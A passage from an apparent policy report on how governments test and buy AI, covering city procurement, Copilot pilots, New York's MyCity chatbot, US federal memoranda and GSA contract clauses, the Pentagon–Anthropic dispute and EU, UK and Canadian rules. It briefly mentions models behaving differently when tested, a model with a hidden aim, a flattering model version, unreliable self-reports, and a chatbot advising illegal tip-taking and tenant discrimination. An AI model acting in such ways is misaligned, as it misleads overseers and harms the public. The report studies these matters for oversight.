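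The next questionnaire, from the American Hospital Association (2026), keeps this wording. It also asks whether hospitals use AI agents that complete tasks such as scheduling on their own, but its questions about testing don't mention agents separately.

### How AI gets into a city government without a test

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). The sample is too small to represent all US cities, but the interviewees could explain how a city gets from wanting a tool to using it, which questionnaires rarely capture. All seven cities already used AI from outside suppliers, and five had no capacity to build their own.

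For a large purchase, a city usually publishes its requirements, and vendors reply with written proposals. In one city, about ten employees scored each proposal on several criteria. The city then invited the best three vendors to give a live demonstration and negotiated a contract. This process doesn't require the city to test the product, and cities often couldn't test it anyway because they had to sign the contract to get access. After problems appeared in use, three employees regretted how they had negotiated a contract. Another city had trouble reaching its vendor and discovered that the contract entitled it to only five support calls.

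A city could solve this with an acceptance clause like the British one, under which it signs first and pays only after the product passes. But cities acquire many AI tools without negotiating a contract. They let employees use a purchasing card to buy things below a set price without asking for bids, and in some cities employees don't have to tell anyone else. A procurement director explained that cities use these price limits to sort purchases by risk. This makes sense for pencils and school buses but works badly for AI, because even a free tool can give residents wrong information or collect their data.

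One city's trial of generative AI cost $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that recorded people without proper consent, and an IT director worried that the vendor could use confidential government business to improve its models. Johnson and colleagues also mention that the software company Palantir once donated a predictive policing system to New Orleans. Cities can avoid this loophole. One of the seven sends even donated products through its central review, and three had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools.

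When a review does happen, it may not cover whether the AI works. The cities' usual checks covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, on the assumption that software does what its programmers intended. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers. Vendors often didn't volunteer such basic information. Much of what officials knew about AI came from sales demonstrations, and one procurement specialist said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI."

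Employees also complained of having little leverage over vendors, as one would expect of small customers. Some rejected a worrying product or negotiated changes to it. They also gave many examples of rejecting an AI system because it was too expensive, so cities clearly can turn products down. But a city will rarely reject a product for failing too often if nobody has measured how often it fails.

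These accounts may give too favorable a picture of the average city. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and most were fairly large, while employees of smaller cities felt especially unprepared. The interviews are also more than two years old, and several cities were planning changes at the time.

Participants in techUK's 2026 workshop described vendors switching on AI features in products already under contract, which bypasses review without any new purchase, even one on a purchasing card. A workshop can't establish how common this is, but the account is fairly credible because techUK represents technology companies and has no obvious reason to make vendors look bad. It also suggests a limit to every survey of buyers, who can't report whether they tested a feature they don't know they have.

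### What vendors disclose when buyers ask

A city without experts could ask the vendor for test results. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, made this easier by writing the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about how a product works, what data it uses and how well it performs. More than 300 public bodies and hundreds of vendors have used it.

For *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues read 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. The vendors' answers often lacked the detail about design, evaluation or governance officials would need to make a decision.

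Even when a vendor reports a result, a city may not be able to check it. If each vendor uses its own private test, the city can't repeat the test or compare two vendors' scores. It has to trust that the vendor chose fair cases and marked them honestly.

Kuehnert and colleagues attribute much of the missing detail to conflicting aims. Officials wanted the form to help them assess risks, while vendors often treated it as marketing or a formality. Many completed forms are public, so a frank answer could help a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer. Filling in the form is voluntary, but a vendor must submit one to join the coalition. The coalition mainly checks that the form is complete and leaves each government to judge the content, so a vendor gets the benefit of taking part whether or not its answers are informative.

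This sample may also overstate how open vendors are, because those that complete a voluntary form are probably more forthcoming than those that don't. But a vendor that wrote little on the form may have told a serious customer more in private. The forms can't be used to measure how much testing vendors do, because they record only what vendors were willing to write down.

Kuehnert and colleagues would keep the FactSheet, but they think it works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. The form can establish what the product is and give officials something to ask about, and the evidence should then come from further discussion, hands-on testing or an outside evaluator. This approach seems right for a city whose technical team can tell when an answer is evasive. It helps less in the cities that most need the form, where officials told Johnson and colleagues that they didn't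 know what to ask.

Even those officials can notice when test results are missing, and they don't need to understand machine learning to ask for a trial. An agency could bring 50 real past enquiries to a meeting, with personal details removed, and have the vendor run them while agency staff judge the answers. If all 50 answers were acceptable, the failure rate on such enquiries would probably be below 6%. That bound is loose, but it would be based on the agency's own cases and its staff's judgement.

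## What public bodies' pilots of AI assistants measured

Some governments have let thousands of staff use an AI assistant in their ordinary work for months. The best-documented trials are of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds a language model to Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs and can search any file its user has permission to open.

Australia's pilot came first, and the Digital Transformation Agency reported its results in *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024). Britain followed with an experiment in 12 organisations, which the Government Digital Service reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Two of the 12 also published their own evaluations: the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) and the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*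 (2026).

| Trial | Licences | Length | Comparison group | Main results | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, nearly 60 agencies | 5,765 or 7,769 (official figures differ) | 6 months, early 2024 | None, but a survey before use | 69% said they worked faster, 61% said they worked better | Advice to agencies on choosing and setting up products |
| UK, 12 organisations | 20,000 | 3 months, late 2024 | None | Users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day | Ministers reported the findings to Parliament |
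| Business and Trade | 1,000 | 3 months, late 2024 | A few non-users, for interviews and set tasks | 72% satisfied, no good evidence of higher productivity | Licences withdrawn, value for money still under review |
| Work and Pensions | 3,549 | 6 months to March 2025 | 2,535 non-users | An estimated 19 minutes a day saved | All staff got a free version that the trial had not covered |

### What users reported and what observers saw

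The 26 minutes saved a day is an average of users' estimates, not a timed measurement. Near the end of the experiment, the Government Digital Service asked users to choose a range, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour, and averaged the midpoints. The 7,115 people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had not used it at all, while Microsoft's data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days.

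The Department for Work and Pensions improved on this by also surveying staff without Copilot and adjusting for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. But its figure still relies on what people said about their own work, and the licence holders had either volunteered or been nominated by colleagues. Copilot probably saves office workers some time, but how much is unknown.

The Department for Business and Trade was the only one of the four to check such estimates directly. It watched 11 people do short fictional tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and a second analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. They also made slides faster (11 minutes compared with 19), but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. In a spreadsheet task they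 were slower and less accurate, although staff who kept diaries had estimated that Copilot saved them over half an hour each time they analysed data.

With two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain much of the results. This is still the most useful part of the evaluation for a buyer worried about errors. It took 11 sessions of about an hour each.

The diaries could have produced a failure rate too. Staff recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot in them and answered several questions about each, but the department asked about false information only once, for the whole pilot. Of the 300 people whose diaries it analysed, 22% had noticed Copilot presenting something false or misleading as fact, and another 11% weren't sure. These are percentages of people, not of uses, so they don't show how often Copilot was wrong. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed, and some users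 admitted that they didn't check everything.

This seems a waste, because a pilot generates far more cases than any test a buyer could write. Licence holders in this department used Copilot an average of 72 times each. At the same rate, the 20,000 people in the larger experiment would have used it 1.44 million times, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would have turned up about 144 times, though somebody would have had to recognise and report it.

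### Faults that appeared in real offices

In the Australian trial, Copilot showed some staff sensitive documents that they should not have been able to see, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*. This happened mainly because agencies had stored the files carelessly or set the wrong permissions. Those mistakes had done little harm while nobody could find the files, but Copilot made them easy to find. A vendor's demonstration on tidy sample data would not have revealed this problem.

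The trial also gave the vendor a reason to respond to complaints. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* explains that Microsoft attended the governing board's meetings as an observer and reported its progress on problems agencies had logged. The Digital Transformation Agency first took outside advice on conflicts of interest. About 16% of the logged problems concerned a screen reader for blind users. Microsoft also said it was working on a permanent fix for a clash with another company's software for labelling classified documents. These were faults in how Copilot connected to other programs, which are much easier for a vendor to fix than a model's tendency to invent things.

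Microsoft also changed the product during the trial. Copilot ran on a version of GPT-3.5 until May 2024, when Microsoft moved it to GPT-4 Turbo. The trial ended in June, so most of the participants' experience was with a model the agencies no longer had.

Some agencies did not allow Copilot to transcribe meetings after staff said they were uncomfortable being recorded or felt pressure to consent. Others barred staff from using it with sensitive information. These restrictions suggest that buyers will refuse part of a product in response to a pilot's findings when staff object and the feature is easy to switch off. But neither restriction was based on measuring how often Copilot made mistakes, and neither required Microsoft to change anything.

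### Trials without a pass mark

Safety was among the aims of some of these trials. The Australian government wanted to know whether agencies could use Copilot safely and responsibly, and its Department of the Treasury asked the same question in *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)*. The Department for Business and Trade asked whether staff were following its rules on acceptable use. But the aims and methods set out in the four evaluations include no maximum error rate and no event that would stop the trial. Officials may have had unpublished limits, but those can't reassure anyone else.

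The Department for Work and Pensions can set a pass mark. Its contract with Route 101, for example, forbids it to certify work while any serious fault remains open. But it got Copilot through an existing kind of office subscription, and looked at whether staff would find it useful.

The nearest thing to a pass mark was a financial break-even point. iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain* reported the Australian Treasury's estimate that a mid-level employee's licence would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work. By that standard, almost any of the time savings above would justify buying Copilot. The calculation leaves out the cost of errors that staff don't catch, though IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* quoted one participant's complaint that Copilot "often created fictional information".

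This approach is defensible because an office assistant mostly drafts text that a civil servant then reads, so most of its errors do little harm. The British trials also had a fixed end date, and the Department for Business and Trade withdrew the licences even though users were disappointed. Fixed end dates are good practice because anyone who wants to continue a pilot has to make a case for it.

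The pilots did not keep untested products out. In April 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot that its evaluation had not covered. This version was safer in one respect, because it could not access the department's files. The earlier trial had also left out frontline staff, such as those in job centres. Partway through the cross-government experiment, Microsoft introduced Copilot "agents", assistants that connect to an organisation's own data. The evaluators left them out of the study, although many departments were eager to try them.

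Ministers told Parliament that the Copilot experiment had used a "robust methodology" (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025). The method was a reasonable way to find out whether staff liked Copilot.

An evaluation can also come out too late to help other buyers. The Department for Business and Trade ended a trial of Redbox, an assistant it had built itself, in March 2025. Its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out 18 months later, after the government had replaced the department.

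### The 2026 pilots

Newer pilots cover much the same questions. The US health department plans one for employees who need more than a chatbot, to learn how they use more sophisticated AI and what it would take to deploy it widely (Kelley, 2026, *HHS plans AI pilot for employees who need more than chatbots*). Japan's Digital Agency surveyed users of Gennai, its AI system for government employees. Just over half thought they saved at least an hour a week, and 31.2% rarely or never used it (AiSeek, 2026, *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied*).

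A more demanding Japanese trial began on 29 October 2026. Government officials draft the answers that ministers give in the Diet, Japan's parliament, and about 180,000 employees can now use a Gennai app to help. According to AiSeek's *Digital Agency offers prototype AI tool to help draft Diet answers* (2026), 102 employees with relevant experience are helping to evaluate the app during development, and the Digital Agency will examine both the quality of the output and its usefulness. This design is better than a satisfaction survey for finding errors, because these employees can recognize a correct answer.

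The agency already plans a full rollout for the session that starts in January 2027. It intends to make improvements first and could still delay the launch. But a trial that starts about two months before the planned launch is more likely to produce a list of fixes than a decision not to launch.

### The MyCity chatbot

In all these trials, government employees used the assistant, and the public did not interact with it directly. New York City's chatbot, however, answered business owners directly.

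New York City launched its chatbot as a pilot in 2023, under Mayor Eric Adams. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and answered questions about starting and running a business. In 2024, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY asked it about the law. It described illegal conduct in its answers, telling business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips and advising landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy (examples from VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot*).

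It is unclear what testing the city did before the chatbot's launch. Its technology office hired outside companies for quality assurance on MyCity, the much larger website project that included the chatbot, but that doesn't show that anyone checked the chatbot's legal advice. The officials involved understood the danger of wrong answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a panel discussion in which the city's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, brought up an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. A founder of Nuvalence, a contractor on the project, recalled that the question in every conversation with Kim's team was "How do we get to yes?" In his account, concerns were problems to work through rather than reasons to slow down.

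This was about the easiest kind of fault for a buyer to detect. The reporters needed only the access any shopkeeper had. The city enforces many of these laws and employs people who know them, so a city lawyer with a list of common questions could have run the same check before the launch.

The city kept the chatbot online after the reporters published their findings, and in March 2025 expanded it to cover city services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot, then two years into beta testing, still did not give consistently accurate answers.

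The refusal came from a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who took office on 1 January 2026 and said within weeks that he would shut the chatbot down, calling it "functionally unusable", according to TechRadar's *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*. His predecessor, Adams, defended it and said improvements would make it the best chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported that at the end of January the city had no date for taking it down, but VICE later described it as discontinued.

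Mamdani made the announcement while explaining how he would close a $12 billion budget gap, and he put the chatbot's cost at about half a million dollars. Its errors had been public for almost two years by then, so the old administration could have known about them. The new factors were a change of mayor and the city's greater need for money. Even if Microsoft had received the full half million, losing it would have given the company little reason to change its product.

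### Who bears the failures

A pilot is the most realistic test a buyer has. Real users ask the questions, the files are as disorganised as they are in everyday work, and the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. The Australian agencies would probably not have found their exposed documents without a pilot.

Even so, the pilots could detect only some of the five classes of hazard. The table gives a judgement of each pilot, based on its published design.

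| Pilot | Failure in the buyer's task | Security and data handling | Rare severe failures | Different behaviour in test and use | Harm outside the buyer's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | If users noticed | Yes, and it did | If someone reported one | Partly, through the known change of model | No |
| UK, 12 organisations | If users noticed | If users noticed | If someone reported one | No | No |
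| Business and Trade | Yes, in the observed tasks | If users noticed | If someone reported one | No | No |
| Work and Pensions | If users noticed | If users noticed | If someone reported one | No | No |
| Japan, Diet answers | Yes, if experts check the drafts | If users notice | If someone reports one | No | No |
| MyCity | Yes, but reporters did it | Unclear | If someone reported one | No | No |

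The fourth class needs two measurements, one from a test and one from real use, and these pilots didn't run the test.

Because these pilots involved real use, their failures could also harm people. When Copilot gave a civil servant a bad summary, she usually had the original and could check it. A waiter whose employer followed the chatbot's advice about tips lost money, though he had not agreed to take part in a pilot or even used the chatbot. He would also have struggled to report the fault, because he had no way of knowing where his employer got the idea. The number of people who acted on the chatbot's answers is unknown.

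This is a strong objection to testing a product on the public first, but a weak one to pilots in general, because a buyer can get most of the realism without exposing the public. The American hospitals that ran a sepsis model silently for five months did this. New York could have had its staff put business owners' real questions to the chatbot for a month and compare its answers with the ones the staff sent. It could also have decided in advance to postpone the launch if any answer told someone to break the law, and the chatbot's answer to the tips question might have been enough to trigger that.

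## What public procurement rules let buyers test

American federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI systems before using them. These are systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The requirement comes from M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's budget office sent to agencies in April 2025.

The agency must test the system, plan how to reduce its risks and assess its likely effects before such a use begins, then monitor the system afterwards. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and are supposed to stop any high-impact use that falls short. An agency that can't see the vendor's model or data still has to test. It can send queries and look at the answers, or give the vendor test cases and collect the results. The second method is weaker because the vendor sees the test cases and runs them itself.

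Much of what agencies buy falls outside the definition. A model that decides benefit claims would count, but one that answers claimants' questions might not, even though a wrong answer could lead someone not to claim. An office assistant like Copilot usually wouldn't count. An agency's chief AI officer can also exempt a small pilot or waive a requirement that would obstruct critical work.

A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, directed agencies to put certain terms into their AI contracts, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). It also asks agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product already under contract, which is the problem techUK's workshop described. Each agency can decide whether to require these disclosures.

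### Documents that vendors write about themselves

In December 2025 the budget office's director, Russell Vought, issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, to carry out a presidential order against "woke AI". The order requires language models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, listed four things that agencies must request from vendors whenever they seek to buy a language model:

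- the developer's policy on acceptable use
- a summary "card" describing the model, the system around it or its data, often with the risks the developer found and its benchmark scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

Large developers publish most of this information anyway. An agency that wants more can ask how the developer trained the model, which instructions and filters are used with it, how it scored on the vendor's own bias tests, and what any reseller changed.

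The obvious criticism is that vendors assess themselves. A developer chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results, and M-26-04 doesn't require the agency to repeat any of them. The completed FactSheets that American cities receive show how little a vendor may write about its own product. But documents are easy to request, and the agency can check some of their contents. For example, an agency that receives bias test results could run a sample of the same questions through its own account.

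The memorandum also gives the documents some legal force. Under it, agencies should name the relevant requirements as "material" to payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This probably also increases the vendor's legal risk from making a false statement, because lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the law used against eClinicalWorks, depend on whether a falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay.

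Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This caution is partly sensible, because weights are a developer's most valuable secret, and few agencies could keep them safe or would know how to examine them. But in Anthropic's auditing experiment, only the teams with access to weights and training data found the model's hidden aim. An agency could instead ask for supervised access on the developer's premises, so the developer would not have to hand anything over.

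The memorandum exempts several kinds of purchase. It encourages agencies to apply its rules to national security systems but doesn't require it. Agencies also don't have to apply the rules to models under free, open-source licences, though they should still check such models before use. The rules don't cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

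Even where the rules apply, a reseller may not have the information. Vought acknowledged that what an agency can learn through an intermediary depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

### A federal clause with a right to test

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that the rest of the federal government can buy through. Since 19 October 2026, its clause 552.239-7001 has given agencies a right to run their own tests on language models. GSA adopted the clause as a "deviation" from its regulations, so it applies now, before formal rulemaking.

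The clause covers chatbots, agents and similar products when the language model is a material feature and handles government data. It also covers AI-enabled document tools, so an agency buying an office assistant under these terms should get the same rights. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. So a federal agency with this clause in its contract could probably test a model's safeguards even if the developer's standard terms forbid it.

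*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the government's right to run "automated assessments" for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. Zava adds that the tests can cover the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users. This is valuable because the results reflect the agency's own settings rather than a demonstration account's. The contractor must make "best efforts" to supply the tools and interfaces for these tests.

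The testing is still black-box, so it won't reveal much about a hidden aim or about models the developer keeps for internal use. The clause also doesn't require agencies to run any tests.

**Replacement models.** Before the contractor retires or replaces a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try the successor alongside the old one. The minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. One full-time member of the benefits agency's staff, spending two minutes on each answer, could check about 4,700 answers in 30 days. If none were bad, the replacement would probably give no more than 64 bad answers a month. In 15 days the same person could check half as many, and the limit would rise to 128. A second checker would bring it back to 64, so 15 days is short but usable for an agency that has its test cases ready.

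A reseller can't promise even this much when the developer decides the retirement date. It must pass on the developer's notice within five business days, then make best efforts to provide access to the successor once it is available.

The contractor has seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The notice must explain the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. This goes well beyond standard commercial terms, but the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the problem. The benefits agency would answer about 23,000 enquiries in that time. A notice about the flattering version of GPT-4o could have met the deadline and still arrived too late to be useful. After Claude Code's decline began in 2026, the seven days might not have started for weeks.

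**Records of agents' actions.** For systems that act on their own, the agency can get a summary of the steps the system took, which model handled each request, and which sources it used. The agency could compare this summary with what happened, for example by checking whether the clinic received a referral that an assistant recorded as sent. But the contractor only has to summarise what the system already records, and only has to use best efforts to build any required capability that doesn't exist when the contract starts. The clause includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which seems right, since a model's account of its own work can be wrong.

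**Refusal.** The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it terminates a contract because the contractor breached it, the contractor may also have to pay part of the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

This last term helps when replacing a faulty product would cost an agency more than keeping it. Suppose an agency, like the hospital in the earlier example, would lose $400,000 by keeping the product and $500,000 by replacing it. If the order is worth $1 million and the whole $500,000 counts as removal costs, the contractor would owe the agency up to $250,000. With the full payment, replacing the product would cost the agency $250,000, which is less than the cost of keeping it.

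However, developers sometimes sell to the government for almost nothing. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA's $1-per-user offer for Claude would run until the end of October. On an order for 10,000 users at that price, 25% is $2,500. Withholding payment would also have little effect on the developer, though it might care a great deal about losing a prominent customer or the chance of larger sales later.

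### What changed between the drafts

GSA published the first draft of its AI data-safeguarding clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and a second draft in June. Companies objected to both, and GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares the two drafts. Comparing the March draft with the final terms shows how much the clause changed.

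| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI it covers | AI that contractors sell to the government or use in their work for it | Language models that process government data, but not those built into common products such as word processors | Language models the government buys, including AI-enabled document tools |
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Contractor must "ensure" the system follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
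| Responsibility for other suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider in the chain | Separate duties for four types of supplier | Duties pass to suppliers that handle government data, and the contractor makes best efforts to vet them |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

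Some of the objections were persuasive. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for its AI developer's compliance with every term, although it had accepted the developer's conditions by clicking through a web page and could not negotiate them. The final clause reduces this problem, but if the developer's servers process the agency's documents, the company probably still has to get the developer to accept the duties.

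Developers of downloadable models had a better case for exemption. Nvidia argued that obligations should fall on whoever handles the data. A company that publishes a model's weights never sees what an agency types into a copy running on someone else's machines, and may not know that the agency is using the model. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the June draft's duties for these developers unworkable. GSA largely accepted these arguments.

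"Ensure" was also a bad standard. No test can show that a language model will always be truthful, so a contractor promising this would be guessing. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of this language with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). But under "reasonable efforts", a contractor that tried hard could have met its duty even if the model often gives wrong answers. An agency that wants to terminate a contract over a failure rate should therefore write the maximum rate into its order.

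Other objections look more like ordinary reluctance to accept a customer's terms. The software trade group BSA warned that agencies could lose access to AI they already use. That could happen, but vendors can make the same threat about any condition they dislike. BSA had a stronger case when it asked GSA not to duplicate existing federal security approvals.

*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), from another industry group, asked GSA to describe its benchmarks when it signs a contract. The March draft allowed GSA to keep them secret and classed them as government data, which contractors could not use to train models. The June draft would have required GSA to reveal them only if it cited biased AI as the reason for action against a contractor. Secrecy protects the test, but a company can't sensibly price a contract if it doesn't know what counts as failure.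 GSA could publish the topics, the marking rules and the pass mark while keeping the test cases secret.

The right to test remained after both rounds of comments, but in March the contractor had to supply the tools, and now it only has to make best efforts to do so. Civil liberties groups worried about how the government might use the right. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and feared it could be an excuse to refuse companies whose models give unwelcome answers. An official who chooses both the questions and the pass mark can fail almost any model. The best protection is to fix the criteria before the test, as in an ordinary acceptance test, and to record the results.

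### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A term in the March draft would have weakened safeguards by giving the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barring the system from refusing requests because of the company's own policies. A Veterans Affairs hospital might have welcomed the term if a model kept refusing to discuss overdoses, but it would also have applied to refusals that protect people outside the agency.

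GSA released the draft clause a week after a public break between the government and Anthropic. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) treats that dispute as the background to the clause.

Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. The company's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes" and gave the company until 27 February to agree.

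The Pentagon argued that elected governments and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. Officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but didn't want to negotiate individual cases with a supplier or have a system refuse an order during an operation. The argument is serious because voters can help remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's usage policy.

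Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them could endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, it argued that the law didn't yet account for AI's ability to assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. It also said that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not interfered with any mission. If both sides described their intentions accurately, the exceptions would have restricted the Pentagon very little, and the dispute was mainly about who should decide how the models could be used.

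Anthropic did not give in. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a kind of measure the Pentagon had normally reserved for companies connected to foreign adversaries. The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the original contract, because military contractors would have to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said that other terms and technical safeguards protected similar limits.

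Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. After contractors complained about the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals, GSA dropped both from its June draft. By September civilian agencies could get Claude through GSA's $1 offer.

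In this episode, the buyer wanted fewer limits on the product and was prepared to refuse it to get them. This contradicts the simplest argument for using purchasing as governance, which assumes that a large public buyer represents the people a product might harm. The people most exposed to mass surveillance would have been members of the public with no role in the contract.

The dispute is also some evidence of how much influence buyers and developers have over each other. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, whose full value was under 2% of its annualized revenue of about $14 billion at the time. The threat to the rest of its business was much more serious, yet the company still didn't agree by the deadline. But the Pentagon could get a comparable model from a competitor on terms it found more acceptable. A developer's refusal to sell has the same weakness as a buyer's refusal to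 buy, because the other side may go elsewhere.

Testing could have helped with only part of the disagreement, which was whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. That depends partly on how often it fails, and the Pentagon has the money and test ranges to study this. But the failures that matter in war may be too rare or too dependent on an enemy's actions to measure. Testing can't determine whether the government should compile profiles of its citizens, which is a question for legislators and voters.

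### Duties on developers in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose some information, so customers don't have to negotiate for all of it. Since 2 August 2025, companies that sell general-purpose models have had to give documentation to firms that build those models into their own products. For models already on the market before the duty began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since 2 August 2026.

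The documentation has to help the firm understand what the model can and can't do. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's rules on acceptable use, the formats it accepts and the type and origin of its training data. Most large developers have also signed a voluntary code in which they promise to give such firms further necessary information on request, normally within 14 days.

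The Act's minimum list doesn't include failure rates, so a developer can comply without revealing how often its model invents facts. The documents also go to the company that makes the note-writing assistant, and the hospital that buys it has no right to them unless it also builds something on the model. The hospital could require the vendor to share them as a condition of purchase, though the vendor may have agreed to keep some of them confidential.

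The Act is stricter about systems for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a public benefit. Before selling one, its provider must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance. This is close to an acceptance test, except that the provider runs it and chooses the thresholds. The buyer receives instructions that include the system's accuracy, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

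Public buyers don't have to wait for that date. A group of procurement specialists working with the Commission has published optional model contract clauses for AI, most recently in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for everything else. Under the full version, the supplier tests the system before delivery, hands over technical documents, keeps logs and cooperates with the buyer's audits. By design, the clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract. A city that attached them to a vendor's standard terms would get the documents but might still have to pay for a system that failed its tests. Adding testing terms like those in the British government's template would solve this.

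### A British court case and a Canadian directive

British guidance encourages public bodies to test AI thoroughly before they use it, but the firmest duty comes from equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. One reason was that the force had never checked the software for racial or sex bias, either itself or through someone independent. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret. The judges understood the commercial reasons for this but held that it didn't release the police from their duty.

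This makes it risky for a British public body to rely on a vendor's assurance alone. If the benefits agency were British, it would have good legal reason to check whether its model gives worse answers to people from particular ethnic groups. That might mean adding enquiries from people who write in a second language to its tests. The duty would not require it to measure errors that affect everyone equally.

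The ruling also led British police forces to have the National Physical Laboratory test their facial recognition software. The laboratory reported in 2023 that it found no significant racial difference at the threshold setting the police used, but that at looser settings the software wrongly matched black people more often. A force could use that result immediately because it controls the setting. It might not have been able to work out which setting to use from the manufacturer's training data.

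Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2020. Before launching a system that makes or helps make decisions about people, a department must test the data and the model for unintended bias and other faults that could make outcomes unfair. It must also monitor the results and, for systems with a greater potential effect, have outside experts review the design.

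Departments must also keep the right to access and test a vendor's proprietary software when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and the right to let outsiders examine it. This is practical for a program installed on the department's own computers but harder for a frontier model, which runs on the developer's servers and may have been retired by the time someone challenges a decision. A department could save the model's inputs and outputs, but rerunning an old case would require the old version. Before signing a contract, it should therefore ask how long the developer will keep old versions available to investigators.

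The directive covers only administrative decisions, so a department could still buy a drafting assistant without these tests. The table includes standard commercial terms for comparison, using Anthropic's as the example.

| Rule or contract | Documents | Tests | Notice of changes | Refusal and termination |
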